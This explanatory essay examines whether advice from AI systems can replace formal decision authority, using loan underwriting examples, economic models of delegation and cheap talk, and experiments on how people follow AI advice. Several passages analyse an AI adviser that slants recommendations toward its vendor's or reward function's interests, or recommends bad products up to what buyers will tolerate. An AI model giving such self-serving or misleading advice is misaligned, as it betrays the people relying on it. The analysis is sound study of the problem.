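# Advisory AI and formal authority: what advice can and cannot replace

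## What separates advice from authority?

Advisory AI is artificial intelligence that recommends an action but has no right or technical power to carry it out. Doctors consult such systems about diagnoses and banks consult them about loans, but a person or a board keeps the right to decide. Economics, law, political philosophy and experiments on how people treat advice all bear on how far advice can replace that right. Much of the vocabulary predates computers and comes from describing rulers and their advisers.

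### A loan, a recommendation and a signature

A mortgage lender might use a program to compare an applicant's pay slips and bank statements with the records of past borrowers. The program then displays "approve" or "refuse", and a loan officer reads the file and signs.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, have used automated underwriting for more than 30 years, according to WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026). Fannie Mae's program, Desktop Underwriter, gives lenders recommendations such as "Approve" and "Refer with Caution". The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the line between AI and older statistical modelling is not always clear, so whether software this old counts as AI is partly a matter of taste. Newer models use more data, such as rent and utility payments for applicants who have no credit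 score.

The lender here is the principal, meaning the person or body that receives the advice and for whom someone makes the decision. By signing, the officer exercises formal authority, also called a decision right, which is the recognised right to make a decision that others must treat as settled. That right belongs to the lender, which has entrusted it to the officer. Real authority is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds the formal right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a theory on this difference, and points to shareholders with limited control over their own board and top executives who often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. An officer complies by following the recommendation while free not to, and overrides it by departing from it. If the officer always complies without examining the recommendation, real authority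 has moved to the program, or to the people who built it, even though the lender's rules are unchanged.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for another's benefit. It includes a duty of care, which is roughly to do the job competently and attentively, and a duty of loyalty, which puts the client's interests first and forbids undisclosed conflicts of interest. The officer, as the lender's agent, owes the lender both. The officer would breach the duty of care by skipping the bank statements, and the duty of loyalty by approving a cousin's loan for a share of the money. The lender usually owes the borrower no fiduciary duty, because they are on opposite sides of a bargain.

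If the loan is too big for the officer to approve, a credit committee decides. The officer checks the program's output, adds an opinion and sends both to the committee. The officer is then a supervising intermediary, someone between the AI and the principal who reviews the advice and is responsible for passing it on. A doctor who reads an AI's suggested diagnosis before telling the patient is in the same position.

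### Hobbes on counsel and command

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes devoted a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) to the difference between advising and commanding. He thought people confused the two because both use the imperative. "Do this" can be an order or a suggestion, and so can the word "refuse" on the officer's screen.

Hobbes distinguished advice from authority first by who benefits. A command rests on the will of the person who gives it, and Hobbes held that everyone's will aims at some good to himself. Counsel draws its reasons from the benefit to the person who hears it. This is probably the weakest part of his account, because many commands, such as speed limits, are for the good of those who must obey them. But it gave him a useful standard for advisers. He wrote that the first condition of a good counsellor is that his interests not conflict with those of the person he counsels,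 which is close to what lawyers now mean by loyalty. He called advisers who press their advice for their own ends corrupt, "bribed by their own interest".

Even if a machine has no ends of its own, it can fail this test, because its provider may have some. Hobbes compared a state's counsellors to a man's memory, but saw one great difference, which was that counsellors often have passions and interests and memory has none. A computer program looks more like the memory, but *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes dealings between people and AI as "layered", because the provider is a third party that shapes the exchange. For example, a vendor that earned a fee on every approved loan would have a reason to tune the program towards "approve", and the officer would see only the recommendation.

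Fannie Mae both advises the lender and may buy the loan. Under its *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), a loan that receives this recommendation carries more risk than Fannie Mae accepts for loans underwritten through its program. The lender can still lend its own money, but the recommendation partly reflects Fannie Mae's own interests, so by Hobbes's test it is not pure counsel.

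Hobbes also distinguished command from counsel by obligation. A person can be obliged to obey a command, for instance after promising to, but not to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring counsel falls on the person who ignores it. He added that if someone promises to follow counsel, it becomes a command. So a lender that tells its officers never to depart from a program's output has stopped using the program as an adviser, even if its manual still calls it one.

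Advice and authority also differ in who takes the blame. Hobbes held that whoever asks for counsel is its author, and so cannot fairly punish the counsellor for the answer. He made an exception for advice to break the law, which the state may punish even if the adviser acted out of ignorance. Modern law is harder on advisers, since a client can sue a careless lawyer, but Hobbes's rule describes the loan office fairly well, because the lender asked for the recommendation and is responsible for a bad loan.

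Philosophers now tend to explain the contrast in terms of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authority, such as a doctor's on a diagnosis, from practical authority. An expert's judgment is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directive is a reason to do something. On the common view, the directive is a reason because of who issued it, whatever its content. The program's "refuse" gives the officer reason to believe the applicant is likely to default. The officer's signed approval gives the payments department a reason to release the money, and the clerk there need not believe anything about the applicant.

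### Five jobs that formal authority does

A loan officer's signature serves at least five functions that a recommendation, however accurate, does not automatically serve. If the signature added nothing to the recommendation, the lender could save the officer's salary.

Authority settles disagreement. Suppose the program recommends refusing a loan, but the branch manager, who has watched the applicant's shop grow, wants to lend. Sharing all the facts may not end the argument because, as the economist Van den Steen points out, people who start from different assumptions can disagree openly even when nobody holds private information. The officer's decision does end the argument, though not necessarily wisely. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) wrote that when a city's training officer disagrees with the police chief, the organisation falls back on its formal lines of authority,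 the chief prevails, and the training officer's special knowledge gets little or no weight.

Formal authority also binds several parties at once. Before a loan agreement is signed, a favorable recommendation gives the applicant reason to hope and the lender a forecast, but it commits neither of them. After signing, the lender must provide the money on the agreed terms, the borrower must repay it, and the lender's staff must treat the decision as final. A recommendation could coordinate these people only if each of them chose to follow it.

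Then it provides a check on error. Credit files contain mistakes, and a program that receives another person's missed payments will score the wrong person. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-09, Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015) makes the lender responsible for the accuracy of the data and tells the underwriter to work with the credit repository when there is documented evidence of a serious mistake. Noticing is only half of the job, though. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, observe that an AI agent with the role of critic may find a problem and have no authority to stop the work. The loan officer can hold the file. (Whether officers' overrides are on average better than the recommendations they replace is a separate matter, and an empirical one.)

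Whoever signs a decision answers for the result. A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae makes formal promises about it, known as representations and warranties. Fannie Mae waives some of these for loans that its program approved, but under its *Selling Guide* the waiver lapses if grounds emerge on which the lender would have decided differently. The *Selling Guide* also requires the lender to confirm after closing that it met every condition attached to the approval and has the documents to prove it. The adviser takes on some of the risk, which Hobbes would not have required, but the lender still makes the decision.

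Last, formal authority gives the people affected a reason to accept the outcome. A refused applicant will seldom agree with the refusal, but may accept that someone with the standing to decide considered the case. Borrowers seem to care about this. PwC's *Consumer Lending Radar Survey 2026* (2026) found that roughly three-quarters had concerns about AI making lending decisions, and a clear majority wanted a person involved at final approval. PwC, a consultancy, expects comfort to grow with familiarity, and it may be right. The survey measures legitimacy in the empirical sense, which is whether people accept someone's right to decide for them. No survey can establish legitimacy in the moral sense, which is whether the decider has that right. Borrowers might come to accept a lender's program even though it treated them unfairly, or continue to resent one that was fair.

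### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI advice is "replacing" human authority may mean that the advice improves decisions, that it makes a person's right to decide unnecessary, or that the adviser in effect already decides. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

The claim that advice can improve decisions is the least controversial of these. Even Hobbes, who opposed divided power, wanted his sovereign to have good counsellors. The political theorist Gabriella Slomp, in *The Inconvenience of the Legislator's Two Persons*, reads him as offering counsel as a safety net against bad commands. Rulers are ordinary people with passions and poor judgment, and an adviser can help with the judgment, though the passions will remain. The lender can test the claim by counting whether fewer loans go bad and fewer sound applicants are turned away with the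 program. If so, that would be a good reason to buy the program, but it would not settle who should sign.

The claim that advice makes a decision right unnecessary is far stronger, and Hobbes rejected it. He granted that many eyes see more than one, but held that many counsellors help only when one person makes the final decision. He also denied counsellors any right to have their advice followed because, as Slomp explains, such a right would divide the sovereign's power. The loan example can test the claim. If the signature were removed and everything else stayed the same, the program's advice would still conflict with the branch manager's view, but nobody could settle the disagreement, and nobody would have promised the applicant any money.

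A lender that lets a model approve loans has given it a decision right, so the model is no longer an adviser. According to WTOP, the lenders furthest ahead with AI use specialised models to make decisions, and a consultant it interviewed says that two of them will approve a borrower in eight minutes. These lenders have decided in advance that the model's output will count as their decision, and the resulting loan binds them just as a signed one would. They therefore don't show that advice can replace authority. A lender would show that if nothing and nobody had the power to commit the firm, and loans still went out because of good recommendations. It is hard to picture how that would work, except perhaps among people who already agreed on nearly everything.

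The remaining claim, that the adviser in effect already decides, is about real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's formal model, a principal can always reverse a subordinate's proposal but will sensibly accept it if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, because overruling it may well lead to a worse choice. Rubber-stamping therefore need not be laziness, but a principal with too many decisions to look into ends up endorsing many poor projects along with the good ones. An officer with sixty files to review is in much the same position.

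Simon's definition goes further, treating "real" authority simply as authority. A subordinate accepts authority, he wrote, whenever he lets another's decision guide his behaviour "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits". By that standard, an officer who thinks an application looks sound but signs "refuse" only because the program recommended it has accepted the program's authority. Hobbes would say that the officer was under no obligation and took bad advice. Both descriptions fit the same event, because Simon was looking at how the subordinate behaves and Hobbes at whether he is obliged to obey.

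This is why official assurances about human control establish less than they seem to. Most US financial regulators told GAO that AI outputs inform their staff's decisions but are never the only basis for them. Accounting advisers quoted in Lugo (2026), *Banks are using AI to review loans*, say that banks use AI for routine work on loan files but do not let it decide how much to set aside for bad loans. Both statements describe who makes the final decision, but they give little idea of how often that person reaches a conclusion the software had not already suggested. Even a count of overrides would be hard to interpret, because an officer who approves 98 out of 100 recommendations may have checked them all and agreed with 98, or may have opened only two of the files.

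Zheng and colleagues set a more demanding standard, under which human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise, approval may become a formality. An adviser can also shape the decision earlier, by controlling which options reach the person. But even approval given as a formality has some of the effects of formal authority. If the officer signs without reading, the signature still binds the lender to the loan, and the officer is on record as having approved it if the borrower defaults.

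## When can good advice do the work of a decision right?

A lender can keep the right to decide on every loan while its program in effect decides most of them. Economic models with one adviser and one decision-maker give some idea of how much the right is then worth. These models leave out a great deal, but they can be checked with small numerical examples, and in some of them the right is worth almost nothing.

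### How often the adviser gets its way

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal chooses among several projects that look identical until someone studies them. Her own study reveals every project's payoffs with probability E, and the agent who advises her learns them with probability e. If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best and doesn't need advice. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. If neither knows, no project goes ahead, because at least one would be a disaster and they can't tell which.

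The agent therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a loan committee can identify the best of several deals on its own in 20% of cases (E = 0.2), and its program can do so in 90% (e = 0.9). The program's proposal prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although the program has no right to decide anything. The committee's own judgment prevails in 20%, and no deal is made in the other 8%.

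Even when the committee relies on the program's advice, it will often get the deal it wants, because the two often favour the same one. Suppose they do so 80% of the time, and a deal that only the program favours earns the committee nothing. The committee then gets the deal it wants in 77.6% of cases. These are the 20% where it knows the payoffs itself, plus four-fifths of the 72% where only the program knows them. If the committee also gave the program the formal right to decide, and both stayed as well informed as before, it would get that deal in 74% of cases. The right to decide is therefore worth 3.6 percentage points to the committee. It matters only when both sides know the payoffs (18% of cases) and disagree (a fifth of those).

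But the committee partly chooses how much it knows. In the model, the benefit of studying the deals a little harder is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is the chance that the two sides favour the same deal and e is the chance that the program knows the answer. With α at 0.8, this factor is 0.6 if the program knows the answer half the time, but only 0.28 if it knows the answer 90% of the time. A better program therefore gives the committee less reason to study the deals, and the program's choice prevails more often as a result.

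Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving an agent the formal right to decide is that he works harder when nobody can overrule what he finds. This argument is weaker for software, which searches a borrower's bank statements just as thoroughly after the loan committee has ignored its advice. The vendor might invest less in a product that customers overrule, but that effect is slower and less direct. A lender therefore gains less by giving formal authority to a program than to an ambitious employee, at least as far as effort is concerned.

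The model also assumes that a principal who knows nothing would rather have the agent's favourite project than no project. Aghion and Tirole point out that only this assumption makes her formal authority completely ineffective. If the agent might favour a project that would harm her, and he can prove the projects' payoffs, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows evidence that rules out the harmful one. For example, a committee that understands nothing about a deal except which documents to ask for can still use its decision right by declining to sign until it sees the accounts.

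### What a biased adviser can credibly say

An adviser who has to report a quantity, such as how much a borrower can safely repay, has more room to distort the answer than one who only names a project. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can credibly say under what economists call cheap talk, where messages are not binding and do not directly affect anyone's payoff.

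Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that it is reasonable to suppose a program would slant its answers whenever its reward function, the score its designers train it to maximise, differs from what people value. They think such differences are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts never cover every eventuality. A system with the wrong score will do well by that score even where this leaves the user worse off. In a loan office, the advice may be slanted simply because the vendor earns more when the lender lends more.

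Suppose the right size for a loan is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1 million. The program knows the figure and the lender doesn't. The lender wants to lend exactly the right amount, and the vendor wants it to lend $50,000 more than that. For both of them, the harm from missing their target grows with the square of the miss. (This is the standard worked case of the theory, with a bias of 1/20 of the range.)

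The program cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the lender took its reports at face value, the vendor would gain by having it add $50,000 to each one, and a lender who expected that would stop believing them. Broad categories can remain credible because the program could then exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which would overshoot what the vendor wants. Each category has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or $200,000. Three categories therefore need at least $600,000 and four need at least $1.2 million, so only three fit into the range. The program can credibly report "small" (up to about $133,000), "medium" (up to about $467,000) or "large", but nothing more precise.

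A lender who hears one of these words lends the amount in the middle of that category, which is about $67,000, $300,000 or $733,000. Suppose a borrower should get $120,000, but the vendor would like the loan to be $170,000. Saying "small" leads to a loan $103,000 below the vendor's preferred amount, and saying "medium" leads to one $130,000 above it, so the vendor does slightly better by honestly saying "small".

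The lender's average squared error, counting the whole range as 1, is then about 0.016, which corresponds to a typical miss of $126,000. Without any advice it would lend $500,000 every time and typically miss by $289,000, so the three words help a lot. But if the lender let the program set the amount, every loan would be exactly $50,000 too big, for an average squared error of 0.0025. Keeping the decision avoids that bias, but the detail lost in the advice adds far more error than the bias would.

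*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that, quite generally, a principal prefers to hand over the decision rather than listen to advice and then decide, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. In the loan example, the cut-off for the program's bias is $289,000, the lender's typical error without advice. If the bias is larger, the lender should keep the decision and ignore the program, because none of its advice is credible. The lender never does best in this example by keeping the decision right and listening to the program, whatever the size of the bias.

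The lender's own knowledge can reverse the result. Suppose its officers can already narrow the right amount to a $100,000 range. If they lend the midpoint, they typically miss by $29,000, which is better than letting the program overshoot by $50,000. So a small-town bank that knows its borrowers might be right to keep the decision, even if an online lender using the same program would be right to hand it over to the program.

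A natural compromise is to let the program decide and keep a veto. Dessein finds that a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, probably because an adviser who expects a veto shades its proposals to get past it. But the adviser in these models is biased but never mistaken. Lenders want a veto in large part to catch errors, such as a credit file that includes another person's missed payments, and the models leave out that benefit.

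The case for delegation also weakens when the decision is yes or no. Suppose a loan is equally likely to earn the lender any amount between a loss of $10,000 and a profit of $10,000. Because of its fee, the vendor wants the lender to approve every loan except those that would lose more than $2,000, and its program makes recommendations accordingly. The loans it recommends approving earn $4,000 on average, and the ones it recommends refusing would lose $6,000 on average. A lender with no information of its own should therefore follow both recommendations, even if it knows about the fee. It would earn an average of $2,400 per application, compared with $2,500 if the program recommended only profitable loans and nothing if it had no program.

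Here advice is as effective as a decision right. The loans approved are exactly the ones the program's vendor wants, whoever signs them. Deimen and Szalay describe a similar result for two divisions of an organisation. One division honestly reports its conclusions, though not the observations behind them, and the other accepts those conclusions. The informed division then gets the decision it wants, whichever division has formal authority.

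### A reporting rule the lender can inspect

Cheap talk is vague because the adviser isn't committed to any way of reporting. A human adviser who promises to be exact will be tempted to exaggerate as soon as the client believes the promise. With software, if the lender can verify that the program always adds $50,000 to the true figure, it can subtract $50,000 and lend exactly the right amount. This is better for the lender than either listening to vague advice or handing over the decision.

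The vendor gains too, at least in this example. Loans typically missed the vendor's target by about $136,000 when the program could output only "small", "medium" or "large", but missed it by $50,000 with a transparent rule. So a vendor with a modest bias might agree to an audit out of self-interest, and the lender would then have no reason to give up its decision right.

This depends on the lender being able to read the rule, which is harder than knowing that one exists. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) studied how far commercial language models can change a recommendation when circumstances change. Vendors train these models towards values such as safety and honesty before selling access to them. Park tested a downloadable model before and after such training, in scenarios with two defensible options. The trained version was much less able to switch its recommendation, even for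 legitimate reasons. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. The training also changed which groups, such as customers or shareholders, the model tended to put first.

A rigid adviser is predictable, which is part of what the lender needs. But the customer in Park's account cannot see the vendor's choices or undo them by rewording its requests. A lender could estimate such a model's bias by running it on old loans with known outcomes. It would have to repeat this whenever the vendor changed the model, and the estimate would be least reliable for unusual loans, where the lender most needs advice.

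### When buyers should stop listening

When a decision is yes or no, a vendor that can fix its rule for making recommendations in advance may prefer a rule that misleads. The obedience condition limits how much the rule can mislead, because it requires that following a recommendation be in the recipient's own interest, given what the recommendation reveals.

Suppose a seller's program recommends used phones. A share p of the phones work, and a working phone is worth v to the buyer. The others are worth nothing, and every phone costs c. The program recommends all the working phones and a fraction q of the broken ones. A recommended phone then works with probability p / (p + (1 − p)q), and buying it makes sense only if v times that probability is at least c. Rearranging gives the largest fraction of broken phones that the program can recommend before buyers should stop listening:

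q = [p / (1 − p)] × (v/c − 1), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose 40 of 100 phones work, a working phone is worth $100, and the price is $80. The formula gives q = 1/6, so the program can recommend 10 of the 60 broken phones along with the 40 working ones. Buyers of these 50 phones spend $4,000 and get $4,000 worth of working phones. If the program recommended an eleventh broken phone, buyers would be better off buying nothing.

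At the limit, buyers follow every recommendation and gain nothing from doing so. High compliance is therefore poor evidence that advice helps anyone but the adviser. The right to refuse still protects buyers, even though they never use it, because the program has to limit its recommendations to what they would accept. If it could place orders for them, it would sell them all 100 phones, and they would lose $4,000 by paying $8,000 for goods worth $4,000.

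If the price were $30, the average phone would be worth more than it cost, so buyers would gain on average by buying at random. The program could then recommend every phone. Buyers would still be right to "obey", but only because the recommendation contained no information and they would have bought anyway.

In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) tested the condition in a preregistered experiment in August 2026. They entered automated sellers in a competition where agents play economic games against each other over 20 rounds. The sellers recommended every good product and, in each game, a randomly drawn share of the bad ones (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all). The buyers came from a shared pool of AI agents and people. Galat and Rizoiu do not report results for the two groups separately, so we can't tell how people alone would react.

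Where the average product was worth its price, recommending everything raised sales from 61% of products to 81%. This was about half the gain the theory predicts, so buyers were needlessly suspicious. Where the average product was not worth its price, recommending everything lowered sales by only 6.7 percentage points. Fully rational buyers who knew the seller's rule would have stopped buying altogether, so these buyers were much too trusting.

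Buyers also learned from experience. Across all the games, sellers that recommended everything sold 78% of their products in the first round but 46% by the sixth, the same as honest sellers. The static formula leaves out this learning because it treats each recommendation as if it were the only one. A buyer who soon finds out that a phone is broken can adjust within a few purchases, but a mortgage lender may wait years for the first defaults, and until then an overgenerous program looks much like a good one.

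### What control adds when people may ignore the advice

Recipients follow some good advice and ignore the rest, so an adviser with no authority achieves less than it could. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) tries to work out how much less. The paper presents a thought experiment in which an AI far more capable than the systems of the time sets a firm's strategy and human managers carry it out. Each of the firm's decisions has a best answer when taken alone, and the firm earns extra when its decisions fit together.

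Gans uses "control" for cases where the AI's choice takes effect and "influence" for cases where the AI can only announce its choice. Under influence, the manager adopts the AI's choice with a certain probability, the agreement probability, and otherwise makes his own. Gans defines agreement in one passage as the chance that the manager's own judgment matches the AI's, and in another as the chance that he follows the announcement. A manager who already shares the AI's view would have done the same thing without hearing it. Advice can improve a decision only if he follows it in place of his own view, so the calculations here use the second definition.

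In one of Gans's examples, an AI advises a bank's risk manager. The manager alone makes the right decision 70% of the time, and the AI would make it 90% of the time if it had control. If the AI can only advise, and the manager follows it with probability 0.6, the decision is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82% of the time (Gans's equation 8). Advice therefore achieves 12 of the 20 percentage points that control would. If the firm also benefits from better-fitting decisions whenever the manager follows the AI, advice achieves the same share of that benefit. The extra value of control over advice is the full value of control multiplied by the probability that the manager doesn't follow the AI.

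Gans's published answer for this example is 20 points, not 8, but the algebra behind it is inconsistent. When the AI has control, Gans gives its choice a 0.9 probability of being right. In Proposition 2, he lowers this to 0.7 when the manager makes the same choice on the AI's advice, reasoning that the manager's confidence is what matters. But a recommendation is just as accurate when a less confident person carries it out. Gans also presents equations 13 and 14 as equivalent formulas for the value of advice, but they give different answers. The table works out the example under each formula. "Importance" is what the firm earns by getting this decision right, and "fit" is the gain from making decisions fit together.

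| Formula for the value of advice | Gain from advice alone | Extra gain from control |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with equation 8 | 0.12 × importance + 0.60 × fit | 0.08 × importance + 0.40 × fit |
| Equation 13 | 0.09 × importance + 0.47 × fit | 0.11 × importance + 0.53 × fit |
| Equation 14, which Gans uses | 0 × importance + 0.60 × fit | 0.20 × importance + 0.40 × fit |

We can check which row is right by supposing that the manager always follows the AI's advice. The AI's advice and orders then lead to identical decisions, so control can't add anything. The version consistent with equation 8 correctly gives zero, but Gans's published formula gives 0.20 times the decision's importance.

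The correction strengthens Gans's main conclusion that formal control matters least where advice is most credible. In the published version, only the gain from fit shrinks as managers become more willing to follow advice, whereas in the corrected version the entire value of control shrinks. Gans suggests an agreement probability of 0.85 for supply-chain planning, where managers can see the data, and 0.4 for entering a new market, where they mostly can't. These figures are invented, but they imply a plausible pattern in which an AI without authority would lose 15% of the value of control in the supply chain and 60% in the new market.

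These formulas come from the April 2025 version of the paper. A later version uses two decisions instead of three, and in its abstract Gans writes that "credibility substitutes for control". Gans adds there that a transparent AI can guide a firm through influence, while an opaque one needs formal control to use its expertise. In a winter 2026 article for managers, Gans draws the lesson that where data exist but people disagree, firms may want to give an AI formal control at first, with human oversight, and reduce that control as the AI builds a record.

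That advice is risky because the model assumes that the firm knows how accurate the AI is. Managers who resist a new system may be stubborn, or they may have noticed a problem with it. Suppose the AI were right only half the time and the manager 70% of the time. A manager who followed the AI 90% of the time would be right 18 percentage points less often than one who decided alone, and giving the AI formal control would raise that loss to 20 points. Giving authority to the adviser that people trust least makes sense only if somebody has checked that their distrust is mistaken.

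The model also assumes that the manager chooses which recommendations to follow at random. Suppose instead that he could spot half of the AI's mistakes. The AI would be wrong in 10 of 100 decisions, he would correct 5 of those, and the bank would end up with 95 correct decisions. An AI with full control would get only 90 right. Giving the AI formal control would then make the bank worse off, because the manager could no longer refuse its bad recommendations. Experiments on how often people follow AI advice, and how well they choose which recommendations to reject, provide direct evidence on which of these cases is usual.

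### Keeping the person at work

Spotting mistakes takes effort, and people put in less effort if their findings can't change anything. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modelled this with a firm that chooses how to divide decision authority between an AI and a human agent. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) summarises the result as showing that a firm that wants effort from the agent may withhold authority from the AI even when the AI performs better, because giving the AI authority weakens the agent's incentive to invest in judgment.

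In the loan office, the lender can do better by leaving the final decision with the officer even when the program is more accurate than she is. Suppose an hour's study of a file gives her the right answer in 60% of cases. If she had to guess in the rest, she would be right in 80% of cases overall, compared with 90% for the program. But if she has the final decision and can see the program's recommendation, she can follow it whenever her own study is inconclusive, and together they are right in 96% of cases. If the lender makes the program's output final, she has no reason to study the file, and accuracy drops to 90%.

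Aghion and Tirole described the same incentive, but with different roles. In their model, an agent puts more effort into gathering information when the principal can't overrule him, whereas here the program could do the overruling. There is little evidence on whether real offices work this way. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

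The argument also weakens as the program improves, because the officer has fewer mistakes to find. Her hour of study adds 6 percentage points when the program is right 90% of the time, but only 0.6 when it is right 99% of the time. She does the work while the lender gets most of the benefit, so once the gain is small enough, she will stop. Suppose she will spend the hour only if it adds at least 5 points. If the program is right 91% of the time, she still studies the files, and 96.4% of decisions are correct. If it is right 92% of the time, she signs without looking, and only 92% are correct. The better program therefore leads to worse decisions, even though the officer's formal authority has not changed. To get her to check again, the lender would have to reward her for the mistakes she finds or take on some of the work of looking for them.

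## Do people follow advice from an AI?

Gans's risk manager either follows the AI's recommendation or ignores it. But people who choose a quantity, such as the size of a loan, can also go only part of the way towards what it recommends, and most seem to. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far people moved towards the advice in an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who could choose their own workplace pension investments.

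### Halfway to the recommended pension

Choi and colleagues asked each participant to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. They then showed the participant a portfolio recommended by one of two OpenAI language models, assigned at random, and allowed them to revise their first answer. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio put 30% of the money into a single very risky product, while GPT-4o's put 40% into the two safest. Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. A small bonus depended on how the final portfolio did in a simulation.

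The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the recommendations they saw, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. It would have been 100% if everyone had copied their recommendation and 0% if everyone had ignored it. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolio, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, but on average they made only about half of the recommended change. They also made changes that the AI had not suggested.

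People took more risk when they received the riskier recommendation. Compared with the safer one, it raised the expected annual return of their portfolios by 1.2 percentage points and the volatility by 2.1 points. It had no detectable effect on return per unit of risk.

Neither the model nor the explanation detectably changed how closely people followed the advice. The result for the model is not surprising, because Choi and colleagues told participants only that an AI system had produced the recommendation. People could react to the portfolio but not to the model's name or reputation, and the two portfolios influenced them about equally strongly, though in different directions.

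The effect of the explanation is less certain. The recommendation's influence was 41% with the explanatory paragraph and 32% without it. A difference of that size could easily be chance in a sample of 400, but the figures are also compatible with the explanation adding 20 points. The paragraph described in general terms how the portfolio balanced return against stability, so it may have added little to the table of products participants already had.

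Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. However, participants were asked about this after they had decided, so some of them may have been justifying the choice they had made.

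Moving halfway toward advice can be a sensible response when its quality is unknown. Suppose a loan officer would lend $200,000, the program recommends $300,000, and the harm grows with the square of the error. If the program is exactly right, lending $250,000 removes three-quarters of the harm that lending $200,000 would have done. If the officer was right, lending $250,000 does only a quarter of the harm that lending $300,000 would have done. An adviser with good information therefore prevents more harm when people compromise than when they follow its advice half of the time and ignore it otherwise.

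Participants made a single choice with imaginary savings, and the models date from spring 2024. Nobody received advice from a person, so we can't tell whether a human adviser would have influenced them more.

### When the AI contradicts a firm opinion

Yes-or-no advice leaves less room for compromise, but it can still make people more or less sure of their own answer. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked them how likely it was that each person was over 21. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information someone receives.) After each answer, an "AI Assistant" gave the advice "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Accurate estimates improved their chance of a $6 bonus.

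People moved their estimates an average of 7 percentage points towards the AI's recommendation, and in 78.6% of cases they didn't move at all. Not moving was sometimes reasonable, because the AI often agreed with them. But their first estimates were on the same side as the AI's answer in only 62.5% of cases. Even if nobody moved in any of those cases, people must have kept their first estimate in at least two-fifths of the cases where the AI disagreed.

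The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first estimates pointed to the right answer 62% of the time and their revised estimates 66%, so they improved by less than a third of what they would have if they had adopted every recommendation.

People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly sure of. Those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less (2.5% on average) raised it to 32% when the AI's answer was "over". Those who leaned only slightly the other way from the AI changed their estimates by about 8 points.

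Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, implies nearly the opposite. The AI said "over 21" for 83% of people over 21 and 30% of everyone else, so this answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.75. A 2.5% chance then becomes 7%, while a 45% chance becomes 69%. This calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. By this standard, participants overreacted when they were nearly certain and underreacted when they were unsure, which is when the advice was most likely to change their answer.

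The large moves may have been more reasonable than the formula implies, since someone who claims to be 97% sure of a stranger's age is probably overconfident. Even so, the average of 32% is still on the same side of 50% as the original estimates. A bouncer who started out nearly certain that a customer was too young would typically be much less sure after hearing from the AI, but would still turn the customer away.

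Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, both overall and for each kind of face. These figures made little difference to how participants revised their estimates. One reason may be that people who received no figures guessed quite well, putting the AI's accuracy at 67% on average, only a point lower than the informed group did. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate did give it more weight, and those who were more confident in their own first estimates gave it less.

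### Human and AI labels

All of these participants received advice from an AI, so Kovach and colleagues re-analysed data from an experiment that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022 to compare AI and human advisers. In that experiment, ordinary people received the same advice on four kinds of task, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They revised their estimates in much the same way under both labels. The comparison is only suggestive, and it tests only the effect of the label. A real human adviser would also make different mistakes from a machine, and people may have views about those differences.

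Earlier research suggested that the label mattered more. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake rely on it less, even when it outperforms humans. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", in which people are more likely to follow identical advice if it comes from an algorithm. Later evidence showed that both tendencies depend on the setting. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as much as a professional salesperson, but less once it disclosed that it was a machine.

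Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. Leaving people the final decision may therefore make them more willing to follow the advice.

Language models also don't seem to be generally more or less persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies in which 17,422 people received messages from either a language model or a human. The overall difference was close to zero, though results varied a lot between studies. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

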